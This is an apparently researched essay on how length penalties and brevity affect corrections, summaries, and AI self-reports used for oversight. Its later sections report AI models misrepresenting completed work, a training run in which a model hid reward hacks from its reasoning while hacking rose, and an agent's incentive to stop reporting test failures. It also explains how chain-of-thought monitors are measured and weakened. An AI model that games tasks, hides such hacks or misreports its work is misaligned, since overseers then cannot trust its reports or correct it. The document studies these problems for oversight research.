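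Length penalties don't always reduce accuracy. Ling and colleagues compared models before and after training with an earlier kind of penalty. A model with 7 billion parameters fell from 54.7% to 48.7% on AIME problems, but one with 1.5 billion rose from 27.7% to 33.3% on AIME and from 76.5% to 85.4% on GSM8K. The smaller model may have improved because of the extra training rather than the penalty, but its shorter outputs didn't prevent the improvement.

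In all of these tests the grader could check the answer against a key, so a false answer had little chance of passing. The losses therefore come from models reasoning too little to find the right answer. They don't show whether a length penalty teaches a model not to mention a mistake it has noticed.

### The nearest test on false premises

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of how length penalties in training affect answers to questions with false premises. Lamparth and colleagues come closest. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on general requests, using a reward model's score minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, and repeated each version four times. The two nonzero penalties would lower a correction's score by 2 or 4 points on that reward model's scale for the 50 extra tokens in the earlier example.

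| Measure | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | No significant change | No significant change |
| Average confidence the model stated | 80% | 84% |
| How often a correct answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |

The answers became only a sixth shorter, but accuracy on open questions fell by 15 percentage points and the model became more confident. Training without a length penalty left accuracy and confidence unchanged, so the penalty caused both effects.

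Lamparth and colleagues explain this as one bias replacing another. Reward models tend to favour both long answers and confident ones. When training penalises length, the model increases its reward in other ways, and dropping hedges makes an answer both shorter and more confident. This is worrying when a prompt contains a false premise, since an answer that accepts the premise without comment can also be short and confident.

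However, they found no significant change in how often the model flipped its answer to agree with a user. This is weak evidence against the worry. With four runs per version, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Changing an answer under pressure also differs from overlooking a false assumption in a question, which a model can do without detecting any disagreement. The result may also depend on the grader. In *One Bias After Another*, a reward model from the same family was swayed by the user's suggestion in 12% to 51% of cases, well below the worst of the five reward models.

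A better experiment would train copies of the same model with different length penalties and graders, then ask them matched questions with true and false premises. It would measure whether each model's answer corrects a false premise and whether its reasoning identified it. The questions with true premises are needed because a model that disputed every premise would otherwise score well.

Developers are unlikely to find such effects by accident. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases in this kind of training, many of them about length. None had measured enough to show that it had removed one bias without creating another. They recommend checking length, confidence and agreement with users after training, along with accuracy.

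### Penalties that spare necessary length

Several methods try to shorten outputs without penalizing answers that need the length. Peng and colleagues start from a problem in how GRPO compares answers. Wrong answers earn 0, which lowers the group's average reward. If half the answers are correct and the correct ones average 1,000 tokens, the calculation treats 500 tokens as the normal length, so even a typical correct answer is penalized as if it were 500 tokens too long.

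Their method compares the length of each correct answer only with the lengths of other correct answers. It also multiplies the penalty by the share of answers that are correct, so the penalty has a quarter of its full strength when two of eight answers are correct. On GSM8K, the small model trained this way reached 86.9% accuracy with 672 tokens, almost the same accuracy as without a penalty and less than half the length. On AIME25, it reached 29.8%, one point lower than without a penalty, with about a quarter fewer tokens.

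The method measures a question's difficulty by the share of correct answers, which works only if the grader is reliable. When most answers accept a false premise and the grader marks them wrong, the question counts as hard, and an answer that corrects the premise receives almost no length penalty. If the grader marks them all correct, the same question counts as easy, and the correction receives the full penalty even though it needs the extra length.

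*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (Tan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also applies a weaker penalty to harder questions, and adds a rule that training must never make a correct answer less likely just because it is long. In the group of eight where the grader passed everything, the correction would then get +0.38, the same as each false answer, instead of −2.65. Training would no longer discourage the correction, but it still wouldn't teach the model to prefer it.

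Tan and colleagues also use a second model to find the sentence in which the reasoning first reaches the correct answer. Training then gives less credit to the text after that point, especially if it contains many repeated checks. This seems safer than a penalty on all reasoning when a question contains a false premise, because the steps that led the model to discover the mistake keep their full credit. With all these changes, a model with seven billion parameters produced outputs 36% shorter than after ordinary GRPO. Its average accuracy was 71.1%, compared with 71.3% for ordinary GRPO, but it was two to three points less accurate on the two hardest tests.

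Ling and colleagues instead use a penalty that fades as answers get longer. A correct answer earns

*1 + α / L<sup>γ</sup>*

where γ is now an exponent, and a wrong one earns 0. With α = 4 and γ = 0.5, growing from 300 to 600 tokens costs 0.068 points, but growing from 7,000 to 10,000 costs only 0.008. Their larger model scored 55.7% on AIME problems with this reward, compared with 48.7% under the earlier penalty, and its outputs were slightly shorter. But this does nothing for short corrections. In the example with 90 and 40 tokens, the false answer earns more if the grader passes it over 87% of the time, slightly worse than the 89% for the ordinary penalty.

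A penalty that applies only above a set length suits short corrections better. Zeng and colleagues don't penalise the length of an answer up to 1,024 tokens. A 90-token correction is within this limit, and so is an average-length fact-checking article, at 765 words or roughly 1,000 tokens. A separate term penalises answers that are more than 512 tokens longer than the reasoning before them, so a long answer avoids a penalty only if the model has also reasoned at some length. The limit stops extreme padding but not moderate padding, because a model can stretch a 40-token answer to 1,000 tokens without exceeding it.

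Developers could also try to remove the length bias from the grader, which would make a penalty less necessary. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method for this on five reward models. Across a set of general requests, it reduced the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same request, the four most advanced reward models now scored shorter ones higher, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. An answer that corrects a premise and one that doesn't are answers to the same request, so a grader that looks unbiased overall may still push a model towards the shorter one.

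None of these methods specifically exempts corrections. If developers exempted every answer that contains a correction, a model could write longer answers without penalty by "correcting" users who had made no mistake. Exempting only questions that people have labelled as having a false premise would avoid this, because the model does not choose the question. However, when only correct answers earn a reward, the labels make the exemption almost unnecessary. A grader with access to the labels can fail every answer that accepts a false premise, so a correction scores higher than those answers at any length that still earns a positive reward.

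The exemption would matter more with a preference score, because it would remove the correction's 0.10-point length penalty. Shapira and colleagues propose a different adjustment, which leaves corrections unchanged and subtracts points from answers that agree with a user's false belief. They derive the smallest deduction that keeps such agreement from becoming more common than it was before training. In the example with an indifferent grader, that deduction is also 0.10 points.

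## What summaries leave out

A length penalty can teach a model not to write a correction. If a text being summarised already contains one, the summary may keep it or leave it out.

### A debunking cut to ten words

The longest text in the table is a made-up news item about the Einstein legend. The other two are successive cuts of it.

| Words | Text |
|---|---|
| 60 | A newspaper column once reported that Albert Einstein, "greatest living mathematician", had failed mathematics at school. Einstein laughed when a rabbi in Princeton showed it to him, and the story is false. His marks in Munich were between 1 and 2, with 1 the best, and his Swiss school gave him 6 in algebra and geometry, with 6 the best. |
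| 30 | A newspaper column once reported that Albert Einstein, "greatest living mathematician", had failed mathematics at school. Einstein laughed when a rabbi showed it to him, and the story is false. |
| 10 | A newspaper column once reported that Einstein had failed mathematics. |

Cutting the text to 30 words removes the reason, which took up 28 of the original 60. Cutting it to ten also removes the denial, leaving only a report of the claim. That report is true, because the column did appear, but a reader who sees nothing else will probably believe the legend. Shortening it further, to "Einstein failed mathematics", removes the attribution to a newspaper and makes the summary false.

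Some qualifications survive severe cuts. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a 22-word sentence in which a football team's technical director tells reporters that a player may miss a match. Llama 2 shortened it to "Armenian midfielder may miss match against Russia", which omits the director but keeps the hedge. The hedge, "may", is only one word and is part of the verb. A denial in its own clause is easier to lose, since the sentence makes sense without it.

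### Summaries of scientific papers

In the largest study of lost qualifications, *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for conclusions that used the present tense, recommended an action, or applied to a whole category of people or things instead of the sample studied. The odds of containing such a conclusion were about twice as high for summaries of abstracts as for the abstracts themselves.

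One of their examples is dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The researchers who tested it concluded that two particular weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A Llama model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary used 18 words instead of 43 and left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks.

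Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries of the same articles that human experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds exaggerate the difference in frequency. If a quarter of the human summaries had contained a broad conclusion, the same ratio would mean that 62% of the models' summaries did, about two and a half times as many.

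Asking for accuracy mostly made the summaries worse. The table gives the percentage of summaries that contained a broad conclusion, when only 20% of the 100 medical abstracts being summarized had one.

| Model | Simple request | Told not to introduce any inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

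Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. They also suspect that human raters reward confident answers during training, which fits what Lamparth and colleagues found about reward models.

It is unclear how much of this is due to length. Peters and Chin-Yee did not vary the length of the summaries, and some of the changes they counted save no space, such as turning "was associated" into "is associated". Setting the models' randomness to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, and the Claude models' summaries were not significantly broader than the abstracts, so a model can evidently shorten a text without widening its claims. The study also did not measure whether summaries dropped denials. In one of its examples, researchers had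 found that coffee "did not" cause significantly more of a certain kind of early heartbeat, and ChatGPT's summary kept the "not".

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, calls Peters and Chin-Yee's study careful but questions its definition of overgeneralisation. A summary in the present tense may be justified, and they checked only whether the original text had made the broader claims, not whether the evidence supported them. That is a reasonable standard for a summary, though it counts some harmless rewording as an error.

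Nobody appears to have repeated the study with the models of 2026. The closest study is *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, in which GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 wrote 300-word summaries of a medical consensus on knee rehabilitation. They did about as well as the experts, but the study covered only one set of guidelines. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* reports that GPT-5 frequently overstated the strength of medical evidence and sometimes confused "no evidence" that a treatment works with evidence that it does not. A summariser that does this makes a false denial by leaving out one word.

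Some qualifications are lost before a model summarises a paper. *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may" and "suggest" fell by 22.8% in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use, from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words. This is consistent with models removing them, but writing habits may also have changed for other reasons. Abstracts are also summaries themselves, and *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields a language model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. If a paywall limits a model to the abstract, qualifications may therefore be lost twice, first in the abstract and then in the model's summary of it.

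### News alerts

Apple's phones offered much shorter summaries, condensing news notifications into a few words. In December 2024 some readers received a false one saying that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The alert appeared to come from the BBC, which complained. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) reports that other false alerts under the BBC's logo said Luke Littler had won the world darts championship final, which had not yet taken place, and tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. Apple turned the feature off for news and entertainment apps in January 2025, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*.

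The clearest case of damage from shortening is Apple's summary of a New York Times report that the International Criminal Court had issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister. The summary read "Netanyahu arrested". "Netanyahu arrest warrant" would have been accurate and one word longer.

Lack of space did not force the other errors, though it may have left no room to signal uncertainty. "Mangione accused of murder" is as short as "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", and a true alert about Littler could have been as short as the false one. The model itself is a more likely cause. Willison (2024), in a blog post on the affair, understood it to be a small model with three billion parameters that ran on the phone.

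### News questions

AI assistants have more room when they answer questions about the news, and they still leave things out. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC organised a test by 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Most of the problems had little to do with length:

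| Problem | Answers with a significant problem | Connection with length |
|---|---|---|
| Sources missing, wrong or unverifiable | 31% | None that is obvious |
| Inaccurate facts or quotations | 20% | Slight; many facts were out of date, such as naming Francis as pope after his death |
| Too little context | 14% | Direct, since the answer leaves something out |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | Possible, if the assistant drops the name of the person whose opinion it is |

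Copilot had significant problems with context in 23% of its answers, while the other assistants had them in about 10%. The Swedish broadcaster SVT attributed this to Copilot's answers being the shortest of the four. That may be right, but the Belgian broadcaster RTBF described Gemini as concise too, and Gemini did no worse on context than the wordier ChatGPT and Perplexity. Copilot's short answers were also about as accurate as the others'. It used the fewest direct quotations, and only 4% of its answers with quotations had significant problems with them, compared with 12% across all four assistants.

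Leaving out a fact doesn't always make a summary shorter. ChatGPT told VRT, another Belgian broadcaster, that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or 11%. Researchers had recorded 219 weather disasters but had enough information to investigate only 29 in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%. The correct figures would have made the answer slightly shorter.

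One of Gemini's errors was to correct a claim that was true. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that this was a misconception, perhaps inspired by science-fiction films. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the International Space Station, instead of the planned eight days, after their spacecraft malfunctioned. Gemini explained the supposed confusion at some length, so a longer answer would not have helped.

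The assistants seem to be improving. In the answers that the BBC assessed, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025, and the share with too little context fell from 22% to 13%. The EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025), but no later round seems to have appeared, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures in July 2026. In a separate study, Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), but that figure doesn't show the effect of length either.

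A test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that monitors falsehoods online, comes closer to measuring whether a debunking survives in a summary. They wrote 30 questions that treated false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia as true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots mostly challenged the stories, and that the AI summaries at the top of search results did so less often. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, the chatbots failed to challenge the story in 12 of 180 answers and ordinary search results failed in 18 of 120 cases. The AI summaries failed more often than either.

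Google's summaries were mostly right, while Bing's, in the same position on the page, failed on most of the questions for which they appeared. NPR did not compare the summaries' lengths, so its results don't show whether brevity was to blame.

### Shortening the same text by degrees

Researchers have to summarise the same texts at several lengths to isolate the effect of length. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) estimates that a summary keeps about 86% of the meaning each time its length halves. Going from 60 words to 10 takes about 2.6 halvings, so the ten-word item about Einstein should keep about two thirds of the original meaning. In a sense it does, since it is still about Einstein, mathematics and a newspaper, but it omits the fact that the story is false. The estimate is an average that gives all meaning equal weight, although a few words can reverse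 the meaning of the rest.

Consistency scores have a different weakness, which is that they can miss omissions. *ThreadSumm* (2026) limited summaries of online discussions to five sentences. Content scores fell, but scores on SummaC, which tests whether the source supports the summary, barely changed. The shorter summaries left out more without contradicting the source. The ten-word item would pass such a test, because the passage about Einstein does support the statement that a column reported his failure. A developer who checked only for consistency would not notice that the denial was missing.

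Removing a word limit may not bring back the information lost under it. *Preserving What Matters* (2026) compared summaries of business documents written with and without a 100-word cap. On the one set of documents for which figures are available here, the summaries written without the cap scored no better than those written with it.

The researchers had also changed the stated purpose of the summary, so they could not separate the effect of the extra room from that of the new instructions.

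The best measurement of lost hedges comes from *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), which covers Japanese YouTube videos about health. Summarising the transcripts significantly reduced the overall rate of hedging. Conversational hedges became rarer, and an increase in formal ones did not make up for the loss. Screening, another method of shortening the transcripts, had no significant effect on hedges. This again suggests that how a model shortens a text matters as well as how much.

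The purpose of a summary matters too. *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (2026) had two models summarise paragraphs either to answer a question they had already seen or for a reader whose questions were still unknown. The summaries for a known question answered it better than the paragraph with sentences deleted at random. On questions the models had not seen, the general summaries also beat random deletion, but those by GPT-6.1 Sol, the stronger summariser, did worse than LLMLingua-2, a program that shortens a text by deleting individual words. A summariser that doesn't know the reader will ask whether a claim is true may leave out the answer.

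Nobody appears to have measured how often denials disappear as summaries get shorter. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) does treat them as a hazard, since its instructions for writing test texts that are easy to summarise rule out "buried negations". Published fact-checks would be good material for measuring the loss because each comes with a verdict. Researchers could summarise them at 100, 50, 25 and 10 words and ask readers of each version whether the claim is true.

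### The case for short summaries

Longer summaries are more likely to contain an error. If each sentence had an independent 3% chance of containing a mistake, a five-sentence summary would have a 14% chance of containing at least one, and a 45-sentence summary a 75% chance. Real summaries may be worse, because the errors are not evenly spread. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that summaries by most of the models tested became less faithful to the source towards the end, and that the decline was steeper in long summaries. A correction at the end of a long summary is therefore in the least reliable part.

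A short summary can also keep the denial if it starts with the verdict. The item about Einstein fits into ten words as "Einstein never failed mathematics; his school gave him top marks." Leaving out the newspaper, the rabbi and the marking scales makes room for a brief reason. A reader who trusts this summary learns the truth, though one who distrusts it will want the scales. The earlier summary lost the denial because it kept the opening of the passage, where the claim was, and not because of the ten-word limit.

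Putting the verdict first is harder when the source has no simple verdict. After the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, the United States Geological Survey estimated a 35% probability that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. Neither "true" nor "false" would have summarized that estimate fairly. According to EBU's report, Gemini's answer to the Spanish broadcaster RTVE included only the possibility that the toll could exceed 10,000. It left out the 35% probability, which was the most important part of the estimate.

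### Critics that read the source

Someone who has read the whole source can point out an omission in a few words. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to do this. A model or a person answered questions that people had written about short stories and articles, giving a summary of up to a paragraph for each. Another person then looked for flaws in the summary, with or without a list of criticisms written by a model.

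In one example, a summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom. The model criticized it in eleven words: "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." The story ends by naming Minecraft, so anyone who has it can check the criticism quickly.

People with this help found about 50% more flaws. They also found the intended flaw 50% more often in summaries that writers had been asked to make misleading. The experiment counted flaws, though, and a person who finds more of them does not necessarily judge the summary more accurately overall.

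Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful criticisms of summaries, but they saw no clear sign that the models' ability to explain a flaw was catching up with their ability to detect one. Similarly, an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument may be able to tell that it is flawed without being able to explain the flaw.

Later work has used critics for more than summaries, including programming problems and logic puzzles in experiments by Elasky and colleagues. A critic of the ten-word item about Einstein could quote "the story is false" to make the objection easy to check, much as Khan and colleagues' debaters quoted lines from their stories.

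Criticising omissions is harder than criticising programs, because every summary leaves something out and a critic can always make a truthful objection. The ten-word Einstein item omits both the rabbi and the denial. To show that an omission matters, the critic has to explain what a reader would wrongly conclude without the missing detail. This takes one sentence for the Einstein item. For the dulaglutide summary, the critic would have to explain why a result from 26 weeks at two particular doses does not establish that the drug is safe.

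## Short explanations as a basis for oversight

AI systems also summarise their own work, and people use these summaries to decide whether to accept it. A programming agent may change forty files in an hour and then report, "The tests pass and the change is safe." The overseer, either a person or a weaker model, reads these eight words and approves the change or sends it back.

Suppose the change is 2,000 lines long and one line deletes the customers' backups. The refutation, "Line 1,412 deletes the backups", is only five words long, but the overseer doesn't know which line to look at and may have to read all 2,000 to find the fault. Here the overseer has to do the work that an opponent would do in a debate, or else trust the account.

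The overseer can check the first half of the agent's sentence by running the tests again. The second half, "the change is safe," is much harder to check because it covers every line and everything a user might do with the program. Like the claim that all twenty parts of a machine passed inspection, it has no short proof, though a single counterexample would disprove it.

A model's account of its work can be false even if the model never planned to deceive anyone. *why do models task game*, a post mainly about the model DeepSeek v4 Pro, reports that when models misrepresented their work, their written reasoning often showed no such plan, with typical lines like "Let me summarize what I've done." Models that cheated more on tasks also tended to make up more answers to impossible questions, such as those about a nonexistent software tool. Both may come from a general habit of writing whatever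 sounds plausible, though the post notes that they could have some other common cause.

Whether the overseer should read the whole change depends on the odds and the stakes. Let *p* be the chance that the account is false, *L* the cost of approving a bad change, and *c* the cost of checking. If a check always finds the fault, it is worth making when

*p × L > c*

Suppose 2% of accounts are false and reading a change takes an hour. Reading is then worthwhile only if a bad change causes more than fifty hours of extra work. If checking took ten minutes, the threshold would fall to just over eight hours. Faster checks are therefore worthwhile for many changes that an overseer would otherwise sensibly approve unread.

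### Explanations that make checking cheaper

People do seem to weigh effort against reward in roughly this way. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) studied overreliance, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. On harder tasks, people who saw explanations used them and relied on wrong answers less than people who saw only the AI's prediction. Overreliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand and fell when people could earn a bonus for doing well.

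*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Its main example is a maze. An AI says that there is a way through and draws the path. Without the drawing, a person would have to solve the maze to check the answer, but with it they only need to follow the line. A valid path confirms the AI's claim, but a path that runs through a wall doesn't refute it, because another path may exist.

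Most explanations in the research that Fok and Weld reviewed did not help the reader check whether the AI's answer was right. For example, an AI that judges a film review to be positive may highlight the words that most influenced it. The highlighting tells the reader something about how the system reached its answer, but the answer may still be wrong. By contrast, when a system answers a factual question by quoting a trusted source, the quotation alone can be enough to confirm the answer.

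Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies and ask whether people and AI together did better than either alone:

| Did the explanation let people verify the answer? | Tasks | Better together than alone |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 |
| No | 24 | 3 |

In the three exceptions, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, even when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing.

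The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves classified the tasks, after the results were known. The five successes include mazes and trivia questions, which differ in more than the type of explanation from tasks like predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. For many predictions, a person has nothing to check at the time of the decision.

A programming agent could apply the same idea by linking the claim "the tests pass" to the test output. It has no similar output to link to for "the change is safe", but it could make narrower claims instead, such as "the change does not touch the backup system". An overseer can check that claim against the list of changed files, as long as no file outside the backup system affects the backups.

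### More words, more confidence

When people cannot check an answer, a longer explanation can make them more confident in it without making them better at judging whether it is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. One experiment varied the length of the explanations. Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 for short ones. The shortest responses had no explanation and a median of nine words, for example "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

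Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with no explanation. But longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a person rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference too small to be meaningful. Guessing would give 50%.

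People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60% at distinguishing right from wrong answers, while the models' internal probabilities scored about 75% to 78%. The explanations therefore left out most of the available information about the models' reliability. A few words would have conveyed more of it. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where phrases like "I am not sure" matched the model's internal confidence, people distinguished right from wrong answers better than with the ordinary explanations.

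Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to check the multiple-choice answers, and the researchers asked them not to look up the trivia questions. The experiment therefore shows the effect of an explanation's length when people have almost no way to check an answer. An overseer who has no time to read a change is in the same position. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old, and newer models may write more informative explanations.

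A smaller study found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without seeing its explanation of an earlier answer and then after seeing it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

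### Reading the full reasoning

An overseer who distrusts a model's short explanation can sometimes read its chain of thought, the reasoning it wrote before answering. This reasoning is monitorable if a person or another model can use it to detect behaviour they want to catch. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that the relevant reasoning must be in the text, in a form the monitor can read.

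Researchers often test monitorability by adding a hint to a question, such as a user's preferred answer, and asking a monitor whether the hint changed the model's answer. A common score multiplies two rates:

*score = share of influenced answers caught × share of uninfluenced answers cleared*

A monitor that catches 80% of the influenced answers and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72. One that flags every answer scores 0 because it clears none.

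OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, though training a model to write more may not help. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models with different limits on response length. Allowing longer responses could hold back gains in monitorability, even when it improved performance. In their other training runs, the kind of training data made a large difference. Training on instruction-following data gave some of the most consistent improvements, while training on science questions made one model's reasoning less monitorable on programming questions.

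The two findings are compatible. A model that works through a problem at greater length may reveal more about it, while training with a higher limit can change how the model reasons.

Some of the extra text may also be of little use to a monitor. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested this by cutting reasoning off at different steps. Cutting it at steps that seemed to be narration preserved or improved the final answer more often than cutting it at comparable steps elsewhere, which suggests that the model was describing a decision it had already made. The paper does not conclude that long reasoning is generally empty, and notes that on some harder tasks the model changes its answer partway through.

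*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that models often reached correct answers to school mathematics problems through invalid written steps, especially on harder problems. An overseer who rejected every answer with an invalid step would therefore reject many correct answers.

Full reasoning also takes people a long time to read. At 240 words a minute, 10,000 tokens take about half an hour. The usual solution is to have another model read it, which again raises the question of how far the overseer can trust a short report.

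Often the overseer cannot see the full text. The summaries that Claude models show users are about a fifth as long as the reasoning behind them, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026). Some models may also write down less of their reasoning. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) reports that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra does this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-authored a 2025 paper that asked developers to measure and report how monitorable their models are.

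### Reasoning trained to be short

Length penalties might make reasoning less useful to an overseer, since the model could save tokens by leaving out its real reasons. In one earlier test, a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, but in another, penalising reasoning above a certain length reduced monitorability in toy tasks.

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan et al., 2026) compared three training methods on three models with four to eight billion parameters. The first cut off any response over a fixed length. The second gave the model a target length in each prompt and penalised it for missing the target. The third rewarded correct responses for being shorter than other responses to the same problem.

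They first measured whether the reasoning helped another model predict what the trained model would do in a similar case. For example, the predictor might read the model's reasoning about whether one patient has diabetes and then guess its answer for a patient with a higher genetic risk. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the reasoning provided:

*gain = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)*

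If the predictor is right 60% of the time without the reasoning and 72% with it, the gain is 0.12/0.40, or 30%. The gain fell significantly in 11 of 15 combinations of model and training setting, but it did not simply follow length:

| Model | Training method | Reasoning shortened by | Gain before | Gain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B | Target length in the prompt | About 70% | 38.4% | About 21% |
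| Qwen3-4B | Reward for being shorter than other responses | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reward for being shorter than other responses | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |

Most of the losses arose because the models had become less consistent. If a model gives the same answer to a question only 60% of the time, no explanation can let an observer predict its answer more than 60% of the time. Before training, Olmo3-7B answered that every patient with a diabetic glucose level had diabetes and that 99% of the others did not. After one version of the training, it answered that the patient had diabetes in 91% of its responses about the diabetic group, about half of those about the prediabetic group and a quarter of those about patients with normal glucose. Its reasoning still gave glucose as the main factor, but the gain on these questions fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. An accurate short explanation can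 therefore be of little help in predicting what the system will do next.

The second test measured whether a monitor could tell that something in the prompt had influenced the answer. When that influence was the user's own views, the score never fell by more than 0.08, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. Lewis-Lim and colleagues note that admitting such an influence may take only one sentence, while explaining a complex diagnosis may take thousands of tokens. A length limit should therefore interfere less with disclosing an influence than with fully justifying an answer.

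The results were worse for misleading hints in medical questions, such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer". With the shortest target, 512 tokens, the score fell by more than 0.2 for all three models, and for Qwen3-4B it fell from 0.87 to 0.62. In some of these responses, the shorter reasoning no longer mentioned the hint. In most of the other settings, the score fell by 0.1 or less.

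The drop depended more on how much the training had shortened a model's reasoning than on the number of tokens left. One version of Olmo3-7B scored 0.49, while a version of Qwen3-8B with shorter reasoning scored 0.83. So there is probably no single safe number of tokens for every model, and developers would need to compare each model with its own earlier version. The experiment did not cover agents on long tasks, where an overseer is most likely to depend on a short account.

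### Penalising what a model admits

A penalty on the content of reasoning can do more damage than one on its length. In October 2026 Google described a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. The shortcuts were reward hacks, ways of getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

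| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Suppose the number of hacks rose in line with those features, from 100 to 126. The hacks the model didn't mention would then have risen from 11 to 46, and the ones it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. An overseer who only counted words about hacking would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had risen by about a quarter.

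In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacks stayed about as frequent, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

This run did not penalize length. A length penalty slightly discourages admissions, but no more than it discourages any other sentence. That may be why Lewis-Lim and colleagues found much milder effects.

If overseers approve an agent's short report when it says "The tests pass" and reject it when it says "Two tests fail and I could not fix them", and training rewards approval, the agent has a reason to stop reporting failures. Fixing the failures would also win approval, but it takes more work than changing the report. Developers could avoid this by basing the reward on the test results instead of the report.

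### Training for text that is easy to check

Another approach is to reward a model for writing text that a weaker reader can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school mathematics problems. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model earned rewards when the verifier accepted its solutions, which had to be correct in one role and wrong in the other. The wrong solutions gave the verifier harder examples to learn from in the next round.

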